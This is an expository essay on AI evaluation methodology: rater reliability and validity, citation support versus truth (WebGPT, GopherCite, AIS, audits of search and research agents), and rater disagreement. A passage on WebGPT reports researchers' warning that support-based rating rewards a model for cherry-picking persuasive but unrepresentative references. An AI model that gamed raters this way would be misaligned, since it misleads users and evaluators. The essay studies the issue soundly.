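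Revelle found the same pattern in real answers about household tasks. Five questions covered tasks such as ironing and dusting, and five covered tasks such as repair work and shovelling snow. Short scales built from either set alone were internally consistent and correlated 0.52 to 0.58 with the respondent's gender. Scales that mixed the sets had higher correlations with gender, from 0.67 to 0.75. But on a standard measure of how far a scale reflects one common factor, the mixed scales scored at most 0.24, while the unmixed scales scored at least 0.69. Keeping only questions that agreed with one another would therefore have discarded half the useful information.

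Revelle concludes that psychologists should care more about prediction and less about measuring one thing purely. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden hold instead that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On that view the mixed scale is a useful predictor but doesn't measure any particular attribute. For AI labels the dispute matters most with a word like "good". If "good" means accurate, clear and safe, there may be no single attribute behind it. A question that yields consistent labels by covering only clarity would then fail on either account.

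Teams also have practical reasons to favour reliability. They can calculate it from the labels they already have and compare it with a conventional threshold, whereas gathering evidence of validity takes another study and seldom produces a single number. Clifton recommends that journal reviewers require researchers to state how they will prioritise reliability and validity, and penalise those who then resolve conflicts between the two in ways that don't fit their stated goals.

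*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) critiques how researchers evaluate AI agents. Four raters, three of them language models, coded a collection of publications for it. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.834 when they identified which metric a publication used, which is printed in the text. It was 0.536 when they judged whether the publication had used the metric properly, and the paper's main finding depends on that judgement. A team could easily present only the higher figure, but this paper reports both and states that the lower one misses the paper's threshold of 0.67.

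## From "is this true" to "is this supported by the cited source"

The raters for *Measurement Without Validity* agreed most about words they could find on the page. Developers who worry about false statements can also give their raters text to check, by having the model cite its sources and asking whether the source supports the claim instead of whether the claim is true. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, treats these as separate questions, and a claim can pass either test while failing the other.

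### The four combinations

Two sources together provide an example of each combination. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes the successes and limits of GopherCite, a DeepMind question-answering system that backs each answer with a passage copied from a web page. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in the Miami Herald, collects some mistakes made by AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of Google's search results.

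| | The source supports it | The source does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| True | People use all of their brain. GopherCite quoted an article that debunks the 10% myth. | No US president was ever an AI researcher. No short passage shows this, because it takes a list of every president's occupations. |
| False | A journalist won the South Dakota International Hot Dog Eating Championship. Google cited the journalist's own website. | There is no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame. Google linked to the organisation's website, which lists him. |

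Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, invented a hot-dog championship in a blog post to see whether Google would repeat it, and a day later Google did. A rater who checked only whether the source supported the claim would have to pass it, because that check doesn't cover whether the source is reliable.

Checking a claim only against its cited source also leaves out evidence that the system did not cite. Menick and colleagues point out that a study can look convincing to someone who doesn't know that several others failed to replicate it. A source can also be satire or fiction that the system has taken literally. And a true claim fails the check if it has no citation or the wrong one.

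True but unsupported answers can be common. In *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering*, Muller, Wieting and colleagues (2023) tested a system that retrieves passages and then answers questions in five languages. They took the answers that exactly matched a reference answer and asked raters whether any retrieved passage supported them. No passage supported 7% of these answers in Telugu and 47% in Japanese. The model may have learned the unsupported answers in training, but a rater judging support would fail them even though they are correct.

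### WebGPT's comparison procedure

OpenAI made an early version of this redesign for WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and collected quotations before it answered. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, set out the procedure by which raters compared two of its answers:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or should not get an answer.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
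3. Rate the trustworthiness of every reference the answer relies on.
4. Mark each claim in the answer with its level of support and its relevance to the question.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the second answer.
6. Compare the two answers for unsupported and irrelevant information, for the usefulness of information with different levels of support, and for coherence.
7. Weigh everything up and say which answer is more useful overall.

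Raters did not have to do independent research, which OpenAI thought would be "difficult and subjective". A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. For the last step, raters could use their own judgement, but the instructions put unsupported information first among the things to consider, ahead of whether the answer addressed the question.

A comparison took about ten minutes on average. For most of the project, raters could skip everything except the final verdict on 90% of their tasks, and OpenAI trained the reward model on that verdict alone. So WebGPT learned about support only indirectly, from the overall preferences of people whose instructions told them to care about it.

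Nakano and colleagues give two main reasons for having raters judge support instead of truth. Raters judge support more accurately, because claims can be technical, subjective or vague. An unambiguous procedure for judging support is also easier to specify, which makes the labels less noisy and lets the model learn from fewer of them.

The evidence for the second reason is thin. WebGPT's raters agreed with one another 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time, counting a tie against a preference as half an agreement. InstructGPT's raters, whose items came without references, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The items and answer options differed, so this comparison does not show that references failed to help. But there is no comparable figure for raters who judged the truth of the same answers unaided, so the claimed gain in agreement is supported more by argument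 than by data.

Nakano and colleagues also warned that their procedure gives a model an incentive to cherry-pick references that raters will find convincing, even if those references don't fairly represent the evidence. They saw an early sign of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions in a question. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish brings success, for example, WebGPT replied that you can make a wish come true "by the power of thought". The researchers expected the problem to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions.

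For one evaluation, OpenAI went back to asking about truth. It compared WebGPT's answers with the most popular ones on "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. It removed WebGPT's citations because it was concerned they would reveal which answer was WebGPT's. It was also concerned that its detailed criteria might not match what real users want, so it hired new raters who had not seen the detailed instructions. They were asked which answer was more factually accurate, more coherent and more useful, and were told to use a search engine to check anything that wasn't obvious.

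These raters preferred WebGPT's answer 69% of the time. Raters given the detailed instructions preferred it 56% of the time, but they were comparing it with answers by people who had used the same browser and also cited references. We therefore can't tell from the two figures how much the change of question mattered. Nakano and colleagues put more weight on the 56%, because checking facts without references often takes expertise even with a search engine, and because short instructions leave it unclear what criteria raters are using.

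Even the short instructions had to define "accurate". An answer counted as accurate if it had been accurate at any time in the previous ten years, so Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden were all valid answers to "Who is the current U.S. president". This rule kept raters from disagreeing about when the question was asked, but it also meant that an answer labeled accurate might no longer be true.

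### "According to P, s"

WebGPT's instructions left "supported" fairly loose. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives it an exact definition, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A sentence s is attributable to P, the part of a source that the system points to, if a generic hearer would affirm "According to P, s" with a chosen level of confidence.

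The test applies to what the sentence means in context. Suppose a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". Then s is "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". If P gives his birth date as 25 February 1943 and the release date as November 1968, s passes, even though the hearer has to subtract one date from the other.

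Raters apply the definition in two stages. They first read the output with the source hidden and say whether they can understand it. Rashkin and colleagues found that hiding the source kept raters strict about clarity, since a reader who has the source can use it to fill gaps in an unclear sentence. If the output is clear, raters then see the source and say whether it supports all of the information in the output. They answer no if the output has misleading wording, is missing context or changes a detail even slightly.

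Nine full-time raters applied this to four datasets, with five of them judging each item. Their agreement on the second stage was as follows.

| Dataset | Agreement between raters | Krippendorff's alpha | Agreement with experts | Alpha with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/DM) | 89% | 0.69 | 86% | 0.61 |
| Answers in conversation (QReCC) | 89% | 0.76 | 78% | 0.54 |
| Answers from Wikipedia (WoW) | 88% | 0.79 | not measured | not measured |
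| Descriptions of tables (ToTTo) | 92% | 0.74 | not measured | not measured |

These figures are high for judgements about language. Once the raters had experience, they were also quick, averaging 73 seconds for an answer in a conversation and a little over four minutes for a news summary.

The experts were two of the paper's authors, who labelled 50 examples from each of two datasets and then discussed them to reach a consensus. Raters agreed with one another more than with the experts. Most of the differences involved vague text, which the raters tended to treat more leniently than the experts did. In one case, the answer was about John Adams but the source passage mostly said just "adams", and the experts thought this might leave some doubt about whether it was the same person. So part of the agreement between raters reflects shared leniency, but 50 examples per dataset are too few to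 tell how much.

Rashkin and colleagues explicitly avoid judging whether a statement is factual. AIS takes the source as given, so a system that accurately repeats a false source gets a perfect score. They write that anyone who wants to evaluate factuality would also need other measures, such as one of source quality.

A system can also pass by copying the source. Among the news summaries that raters could understand, 99.4% of those from a system that only extracts sentences from the article passed, compared with 54.1% of the highlights that journalists had written for the same kind of article. It's unlikely that nearly half of the journalists' highlights were false.

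### GopherCite's double rating

DeepMind tried to keep truth part of what GopherCite's raters assessed. Raters judged whether an answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply in a conversation, and whether the quotation supported it. The evidence had to be "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true", and a rater who happened to know that the answer was false was supposed to mark it as unsupported. DeepMind used only raters who had matched the researchers' preferences on at least 85% of test items.

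The best versions did well on ordinary questions, giving supported and plausible answers to 80% of a selection that people had typed into Google and 67% of a selection from "Explain Like I'm Five".

Menick and colleagues then tried TruthfulQA, an adversarial set of questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. Raters labeled the same answers in two ways. In one task, they saw each answer with its quotation and judged support and plausibility as usual. In the other, they saw the answer without the quotation, next to the dataset's lists of correct and incorrect answers, and judged whether it was informative and literally true of the real world.

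| | Supported and plausible | Truthful and informative | Truthful | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, the underlying model | not measured | 21.2% | 31.0% | 82.2% |
| GopherCite | 59.3% | 22.2% | 22.4% | 96.9% |

At least 36.9% of all the answers were supported and plausible but not truthful (59.3 minus 22.4, assuming every truthful answer was also supported and plausible), which is more than three in five of the answers that passed the support test. Learning to cite also hardly improved the combined truthfulness score. GopherCite gave informative answers more often than Gopher, but a smaller share of its answers were true.

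When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted the plot of *Fahrenheit 451*. Menick and colleagues explain that such evidence is metaphorical, satirical or about a fictional world, and that the examples used to train raters hadn't covered this. Raters marked the claims as supported, though their comments suggest they could see that the claims weren't true. Clearer instructions might fix that part of the problem.

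Menick and colleagues think the format is also part of the cause. If no web page states that Red Bull can't make you grow wings, a system that gives the true answer has nothing to quote. The false answer comes with a quotation close enough to "support" that a rater can justify passing it. Training a model on such labels can therefore favor the false answer.

TruthfulQA is designed to catch systems that repeat false things people say, so the gap is probably much smaller on everyday questions. But these raters' instructions mentioned truth, and many of the raters noticed the problem. Raters who see only a claim and a quotation may still judge only whether the quotation supports the claim, even if they are told to think about truth as well.

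### Citations in deployed systems

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) used the AIS test to audit four commercial chatbots that cite web pages, including Bing Chat and Perplexity, on 1,450 queries each. The cited pages fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Pairs of raters agreed on more than 82% of judgements. Liu and colleagues stressed that "verifiability is not factuality" and left factuality to future work, because it is hard to judge for all but the simplest claims.

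Recent audits focus on research agents, which run many searches and write long reports. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as research agents. With the leading companies' models, over 94% of links worked and over 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. Raising the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150 reduced the share of supported claims from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

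Onweller and colleagues call this measure "factual accuracy". Their LLM judge compares the claim only with the cited page, so a false claim that the page repeats counts as accurate, and a true one that the page omits does not. The prompt in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) has the same ambiguity. It describes the judge as a fact-checker "evaluating factual accuracy" but then instructs it to decide whether the page supports the claim. A reader who sees only the headline percentage will think it measures whether claims are true rather than whether the cited pages support them.

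*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) uses an even narrower check. It examines a single step of a research agent's work and assumes that the notes passed to that step were faithful to their sources. This is a sensible way to find where an error entered, but a claim can pass the check without anyone opening the source.

Whether a source supports a claim can also be hard to judge. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) audited 4,863 citations from biomedical research agents. Only about 0.7% pointed to a record that did not exist, but 15.9% of the real citations did not support the claim. Two LLM judges agreed well on which citations gave support (kappa 0.755). In a preliminary check, people without expertise flagged fewer citations, with kappas of only 0.29 and 0.51.

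Raters' background can also affect their judgments. Muller and colleagues report that English-speaking raters accepted a passage about the 50 US states as support for the answer "50" to a question about how many *countries* the US contains. But Telugu-speaking raters rejected a translation of the same example. The researchers suspect that people who know the country well read the question more loosely.

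A few studies measure both support and correctness. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, describes how Oumi, a company that offers tools for building custom AI models, put factual questions with known answers to Google. Of the 1,609 AI Overviews it could assess in early 2026, 91% answered the question correctly. But only 39% were correct and also had a source for every claim; another 52% were correct but contained at least one unsupported claim. Broken down by individual claim, the results were:

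| | Cited text supports the claim | Cited text does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in Overviews that answered correctly | 63% | 29% |
| Claims in Overviews that answered incorrectly | 4% | 4% |

The sources supported about two thirds of the claims in correct Overviews and about half of those in incorrect ones, so the correlation between correctness and support was only about 0.1. The true relationship may be stronger, because Oumi checked only whether the Overview answered the question correctly, not whether each of its other claims was true. Oumi also looked only at the passage Google linked to, so the rest of the page might have supported some of the claims it marked as unsupported. Google objected that SimpleQA, the OpenAI benchmark the questions came from, includes some wrong reference answers, and that its questions aren't what people really search for.

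The two measures moved in opposite directions when Google changed the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. On 158 questions that Oumi could assess both times, the share of correct Overviews rose from 89% to 94%, while the share that were correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. The rise amounts to about eight questions and could be chance, but the Miami Herald reports a similar rise, from 85% to 91%, across all 4,326 searches. A team that tracked only support would have concluded that the upgrade made the product less accurate.

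Similar averages don't show that the two measures agree on individual claims, either. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites results from DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks, on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. Those scores are possible whether the same claims failed both tests or mostly different claims failed each one.

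*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories from the same day. The four best answered over 90% correctly, though scores fell when the chatbots had to answer in their own words. More than 70% of errors happened because the chatbot found the wrong source or no relevant one. When a chatbot found the right source, it almost always answered correctly.

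All six did worst in Hindi, averaging 79% accuracy, compared with 89% to 91% in other languages. When asked in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English sources reported different details. Such an answer can be fully supported by its cited source and still get the event wrong.

"Correct" in these studies means that an answer matches the BBC's report or SimpleQA's reference answer. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes a similar test, FActScore, an older measure of factuality that breaks a text into single facts and checks each against reference material. These tests also check whether a source supports a claim, but here the evaluator picks the source, so the system can't pick a convenient one. The result still depends on that source being right, and the survey notes that a report can score well by leaving out its hardest claims or wording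 them too vaguely to check.

### How users respond to citations

Liu and colleagues defend support as a goal because users can open the source and decide for themselves whether to believe it, but users may not do this. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI-generated search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults, on topics from gun control to vaccine schedules. Some participants saw answers without reference links. For the rest, the researchers randomised whether the references were valid or were broken, irrelevant or made up.

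Links raised people's trust in the answer and their willingness to share it just as much when the references were invalid as when they were valid. People who trusted the answers more also spent less time evaluating them. Nakano and colleagues warned in 2021 that citations would make WebGPT look more authoritative and could lead users to rely on it too much. The presence of a citation does little to help users tell a good answer from a bad one, but a support label can still protect them if the developer uses it to remove bad citations.

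Users may even prefer answers with less accurate citations. Among the four systems that Liu and colleagues audited, those with more accurate citations tended to get lower ratings for usefulness (a correlation of −0.96, though from only four data points). The researchers suspect this is because some systems copy closely from the pages they cite. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat closely followed web pages about biological evolution, so its sentences were well supported but didn't answer the question.

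### Adding a rating of the source

A defender of the redesign can accept all this and add a second question, so that raters judge whether the source supports the claim and, separately, whether the source is reliable. Rashkin and colleagues had something like this in mind when they left source quality to other measures. The logic is sound as far as it goes, because if the source is right on this point and the claim follows from it, the claim is true.

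The news study gives the proposal some support, since chatbots that found the right source rarely misreported it. A comparison between WebGPT and GopherCite also supports it. WebGPT's raters judged whether references were trustworthy. On TruthfulQA, its largest version gave true answers 75% of the time and answers that were both true and informative 54% of the time, better than any version of GPT-3 that OpenAI tested. GopherCite did nothing about unreliable sources and barely improved on its underlying model. But WebGPT also chose its own searches, and the underlying models differed, so the rating of sources may not explain the gap.

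Raters can judge only how reliable a source is in general. The pages about *Fahrenheit 451* and Red Bull's slogan are both accurate, so raters would catch neither mistake by rating source quality.

A general rating also doesn't account for how the system found the source. Suppose 20 sources are correctly rated as reliable, but each has an independent 5% chance of making the same false claim. The chance that at least one of them makes it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A system rewarded for supported claims will tend to find such a source and cite it.

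Rating reliability also brings back the disagreement that the redesign removed. Nakano and colleagues say that deciding how to rate the trustworthiness of sources is a difficult judgement call, on which they did not expect everyone to agree. According to Menick and colleagues, a list of approved sources wouldn't solve this because even Wikipedia contains errors and no list would cover every claim of interest. The source for the hot-dog championship is hard to rate because it was a personal blog, but its author was a journalist with a BBC podcast.

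A developer may then try to make the second question less ambiguous too. *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) counts "convincingness" as part of a reference's trustworthiness. An LLM judge scores it from 1 to 5 on qualities such as tone, style, objectivity and coherence, with all names masked so that the judge can't rely on what it already knows. Masking makes the score depend less on the judge's prior beliefs, but it also hides who is speaking, which is much of what a careful reader would want to know, so a well-written hoax could get a 5.

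Together, the two ratings probably track truth well for simple facts that reputable outlets report in the same way. They track it much less well when good sources conflict, and worst when training rewards the system for finding a source that agrees with it. Nakano et al. and Menick et al. both suggest debate, in which a second model looks for evidence against the claim. Raters could also search for themselves, as they did under WebGPT's short instructions. Either approach would bring in evidence that the system did not choose, but raters would again have to weigh conflicting sources, which the redesign had spared them.

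## When disagreement carries information

Raters who weigh conflicting sources will often reach different verdicts. If this is because they are tired or the instructions are vague, the developer should fix the task. But they may also disagree because their values differ or because the text has two reasonable readings. In that case, a redesign that makes them agree removes information the developer might want.

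A team that treats all disagreement as error assumes that each item has one correct label, which is true of only some items.

### A slip, an insult and a long answer

Suppose a chatbot writes that people first landed on the Moon in 1968, a year too early (the landing was in 1969). Seven of ten raters mark the claim as false and three miss the mistake. Those three labels show only that the mistake is easy to overlook. If the developer gives every rater an encyclopaedia entry and all ten then mark the claim as false, removing the disagreement has lost almost no information.

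Suppose raters judge whether a comment is offensive. Everyone in one community, which makes up a tenth of the available raters, finds it offensive, and nobody else does. If the developer picks panels of five raters at random, 59% of them (0.9⁵) will contain nobody from the community and will agree unanimously that the comment is inoffensive. Fewer than 1% will have the three community members needed for a majority to call it offensive.

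When one group reads a comment differently from others, "Is this offensive?" has no single correct answer because the question doesn't specify to whom. A developer could replace it with "Does this contain a word on the following list?" and get near-perfect agreement, but the labels would no longer show this difference.

The last item is a pair of answers with the same content, one of 50 words and one of 300. 60% of raters prefer the short one. Requiring raters to choose the shorter of two accurate answers would bring agreement close to 100%, but the labels would no longer show the developer that 40% like more explanation. It would be better to tell raters who asked the question and why. If the user wanted a quick reminder before a meeting, many of the 40% might switch, and their choice would reflect the user's situation rather than a rule.

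Some factual questions are less straightforward than one about the Moon landing. OpenAI needed its ten-year rule for WebGPT because the answer to "Who is the current U.S. president" changes over time. Whether an item has one correct label depends more on how specific the question and context are than on whether the subject is factual.

### Asking for opinions or applying a rule

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue that dataset makers should decide in advance whether they want descriptive or prescriptive labels. In descriptive labelling, raters give their own opinion, and the dataset works like a detailed survey. In prescriptive labelling, raters apply one view that the guidelines spell out, whether or not they share it. A researcher who studies what people consider hateful needs descriptive labels, while an engineer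 whose model has to enforce a platform's content policy needs prescriptive ones.

Descriptive labels can show how opinion divides, which items people dispute and whether groups differ. Röttger and colleagues cite findings that non-Black raters are more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and that young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ are more likely to rate random social media comments as toxic. In a study of eight countries, views on sexually explicit language varied widely, while people in all eight considered support for mass murder very harmful. Researchers could not have learned any of this from the labels if all the raters had applied the same rule.

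The drawback is that the developer can't easily distinguish a careless label from a sincere minority opinion. Agreement statistics don't help much, because either can produce a low kappa.

When raters disagree on prescriptive labels, either a rater has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate, and the developer can find out which. Outsiders can also read the guidelines and object to the view they contain. But the labels don't show what raters personally think of an item, so a developer can't use them to check how acceptable users would find the model's behaviour.

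To compare the two approaches, Röttger and colleagues had 60 people in the UK label 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They randomly assigned 20 people to each of three groups.

| Group | Question | Further instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
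| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The rise in Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) from 0.20 to 0.78 is much larger than the gain on the 100 claims, where percent agreement went up mainly because raters said yes to nearly everything. That did not happen here, since the figures imply that chance agreement was about 67% in the descriptive group and 71% in the prescriptive group, so the groups used the two answers in similar proportions.

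More surprisingly, the control group's raters agreed with each other no more than raters who gave their own opinion, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed on. The control group had only a brief definition, which required that a post be abusive and that it target a protected group or someone for belonging to one. With so little guidance, raters seem to apply their own views.

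The researchers chose difficult posts, on which three earlier raters had split two to one, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary posts. They measured only agreement, so the experiment shows that detailed guidelines can make people answer alike, but not how often the shared answer was the one the guidelines' writers intended.

Röttger and colleagues mainly criticize datasets that fall between the two types. One hate speech dataset gave raters eleven detailed criteria, but one of these, whether a post used a "problematic" hashtag, depended on the rater's opinion. Preference data for chatbots often has a similar problem. Anthropic let its raters define "helpful" largely for themselves, which is a descriptive instruction, but the reward model trained on their choices gives every answer a single score, as if the raters had applied a common standard.

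### The case for resolving every disagreement

Oortwijn, Ossenkoppele and Betti (2021), in *Interrater Disagreement Resolution*, defend redesigning the task when a dataset serves as ground truth, the correct answers used to test a system. They argue that annotators of such a dataset should agree perfectly, with an agreement score of 1, and that disagreement is a sign that the researchers designed or described the task badly, unless they set out to collect different viewpoints.

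They reason that many apparent differences of opinion are differences in the standard people apply. Suppose raters judge whether a car and a bicycle are similar. Some researchers count two things as similar if they belong to the same general category, which would include this pair, while others reserve the word for near-synonyms such as "mug" and "cup". Two raters could therefore disagree without either making a mistake, and specifying the standard in the guidelines would end the disagreement.

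In another example, raters judged how many missiles the phrase "missiles explode" refers to, and their answers included "some", "most" and "all". Those who said "some" were probably thinking of missiles that actually explode, while the others were thinking of what missiles can do. Oortwijn and colleagues want the guidelines to specify one reading. They object to the common practice of discarding disputed items, because the dataset then doesn't specify how a system should handle them.

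In their procedure, raters first agree on what the key concepts mean, then label independently, compare results and trace each conflict to its source. They may revise the guidelines along the way, but if they change the task itself, they have to start again. By this standard, deciding what counts as support clarifies the task, but switching from "is this true?" to "is this supported by the cited source?" creates a new one, so the developer shouldn't treat the old and new labels as interchangeable.

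This argument is convincing for the car and the bicycle, where the standard is a matter of definition and researchers can choose it, but less so for the offensive comment. Oortwijn and colleagues would handle differences in belief by telling raters whose perspective to take. The question then has one correct answer, but raters from outside that community have to guess it, and they may agree on a wrong guess. A developer can avoid this by recruiting raters from the group concerned, as in a dataset mentioned by Röttger and colleagues, for which women journalists labelled harassment aimed at them.

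### Texts with more than one meaning

Some disagreement remains even when every rater understands the task. In *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*, Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues (2023) discuss such disagreement in content analysis, a method in which social scientists sort texts such as news stories into predefined categories. They call disagreement valid if it reflects a property of the text and would recur if others repeated the work, and they describe three sources of valid disagreement.

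- Ambiguity, where the text provides too little information. A politician may word a promise vaguely so that different audiences can each hear what they want.
- Polysemy, where the text supports several meanings at once. A joke might both mock a public figure and express affection for them.
- Interchangeable categories, where the meaning is clear but fits more than one label. A story about hospital budgets could count as health news or economic news.

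The usual response to all three is to narrow the instructions until raters agree. Baden and colleagues call this "buying reliability at the cost of validity". For example, a rule that counts vague promises as support for a policy would produce consistent labels, but anyone who used those labels would wrongly conclude that the politician had taken a clear position.

The loss of validity differs between the cases. If the instructions assign all stories about hospital budgets to economic news, the choice is arbitrary, but nobody misreads the stories, and a researcher who knows the rule can allow for it. With the vague promise, the vagueness was the most important fact about the text, and researchers can't recover it from the labels.

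The two camps are closer than they appear. Oortwijn and colleagues accept that ambiguity is part of language, and recommend an "ambiguous" option so that raters don't have to make arbitrary decisions. Raters who choose it should say where the ambiguity lies, because otherwise the option could hide faults in the guidelines. Baden and colleagues are wary of catch-all categories, since "other" then becomes the one correct answer for every hard case. A bare "ambiguous" label has the same weakness, because it records that there are several readings but not which ones.

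### Marking every reasonable answer

Another solution is to let raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, compare this with the usual method, forced choice, in which raters must pick exactly one answer. They call the marked answers a response set, and say an item has rating indeterminacy if it has more than one reasonable answer.

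Forced choice loses information in a way that extra raters can't repair. Suppose 40% of raters call a comment toxic and 60% call it not toxic. Let p be the share who chose "toxic", and let β be the chance that a rater who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic" as reasonable. Ignoring careless errors, the share of raters who consider "toxic" reasonable is

p + β(1 − p)

This share is 40% if β is 0, 58% if β is 0.3, and 70% if β is 0.5. The forced-choice labels are the same in all three cases, so a developer who has only those labels can't tell which case applies. If the developer's policy is to remove comments that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic, the developer should remove this one whenever β is above about 0.17.

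This matters when developers choose an LLM judge by how well its labels match human ones. Suppose human raters and a judge would both accept either "toxic" or "not toxic" as a reasonable label for a comment. If they have to pick one, the raters usually choose "not toxic" and the judge chooses "toxic", so they are recorded as disagreeing. A second judge that would accept only "not toxic" would match the raters' labels, and the developer would prefer it even though it misses the ambiguity that the raters and the first judge both recognised.

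Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters with nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, which covered properties such as toxicity, fluency and factual consistency. The models answered each item several times in both formats. The researchers then checked whether the judge that agreed best with human labels also did best at practical work, such as making the same decisions as people about which outputs to block. When they used the standard method to choose a judge, it sometimes performed as much as 31% worse than the one they chose with response sets.

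The 31% is the worst result across the tasks. The first version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), tested only toxicity. It compared five models on comments from the public dataset Civil Comments and reported a loss of 34%. In one comparison included with the study's published code, OpenAI's o3-mini was the best judge but ranked fourth under forced choice.

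The models differed a good deal in how they handled indeterminate items, with estimates of β ranging from 0.1 to 0.53 on the fluency of summaries. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first on that task by one forced-choice measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better at estimating how many summaries people would call fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points of error to that estimate. On another task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the same judge came first under both the standard method and the practical test.

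Nobody collected response sets from people, which is a major limitation. The existing datasets contained only forced-choice labels, so the researchers tried a range of β values for the human raters, based on the values estimated for the models. The problem may be modest if people's true β is low, because the best forced-choice measure, which compares the full spread of labels instead of the majority answer, did nearly as well as response sets until β reached about 0.2 or 0.3. Measures based on a single majority label did worse even when β was small. The judges tested are also old, so the exact losses may not apply to current ones, but a more capable judge could still resolve indeterminate items differently from people.

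The study's first recommendation is a redesign in which developers, where possible, add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. Unlike narrowing, this keeps the question the same and makes the labels more informative. It can also raise agreement. If every rater sees both readings of a comment and picks one at random, two raters will agree half the time, but with a "maybe" option they could agree every time.

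The option won't make raters agree if each sees only one reading, as with the comment that offends a single community. The remaining disagreement is still useful, because it distinguishes items that everyone finds unclear from items that each rater finds clear but interprets differently.

### Disagreement in preference data

Comparisons between two chatbot answers usually record only which one a rater preferred. If raters prefer the short answer to the long one 60–40, the best-fitting reward model scores the short answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. If the developer first takes a majority vote among many raters, the short answer wins nearly every such comparison and the best-fitting gap becomes far larger, even though raters only mildly prefer the short answer.

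Keeping every rater's label only partly fixes this. The short answer still scores higher, so a model trained only to raise its score will give everyone short answers, including the 40% who prefer long ones. To serve both groups, the developer needs to know who prefers which, or why.

In *From Noise to Nuance*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that labelling projects rarely collect such information. They compared the methods in 101 publications on subjective labelling with those of qualitative research, where researchers interpret texts themselves and discuss their differences. Labelling projects typically give hired raters a fixed set of labels, which seldom changes even when raters struggle with it. Wan and colleagues recommend asking raters to explain their choices, letting them add their own labels, inviting them to describe relevant experiences and values, and paying them for the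 extra effort. They use an RLHF example to show how these changes would work.

A reason such as "I wanted the steps explained" would show a preference about the length of the two answers, while "the short one leaves out a warning" would show that they did not have the same content. The first calls for an answer suited to the user and the second for a correction. However, *From Noise to Nuance* is a position paper, so it argues for collecting reasons more than it measures how much a trained model gains from them. People's explanations of their own choices can also be wrong.

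A split in preference data can come from opposing preferences or from indifference. A 60–40 split could mean that 60% of people always prefer the short answer and 40% always prefer the long one, or that everyone is nearly indifferent and picks the short one 60% of the time. In both cases, two different raters would agree on 52% of such comparisons (0.6² + 0.4²). But if the same people repeated the task, those with firm preferences would match their earlier labels every time, and the indifferent ones only 52% of the time. Personalised answers would help people with firm preferences but do almost nothing for the indifferent ones. Real raters are probably somewhere in between, since the people Abercrombie and colleagues tested twice often contradicted themselves, though less often than they contradicted one another.

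### When training needs one decision

Developers can reply that they have to make a decision in the end. A platform either removes a comment or leaves it up, and a chatbot has to send one answer. Röttger and colleagues accept this, and they recommend prescriptive labels for social media companies, which need to enforce a specific policy consistently. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021 ran to 300 pages.

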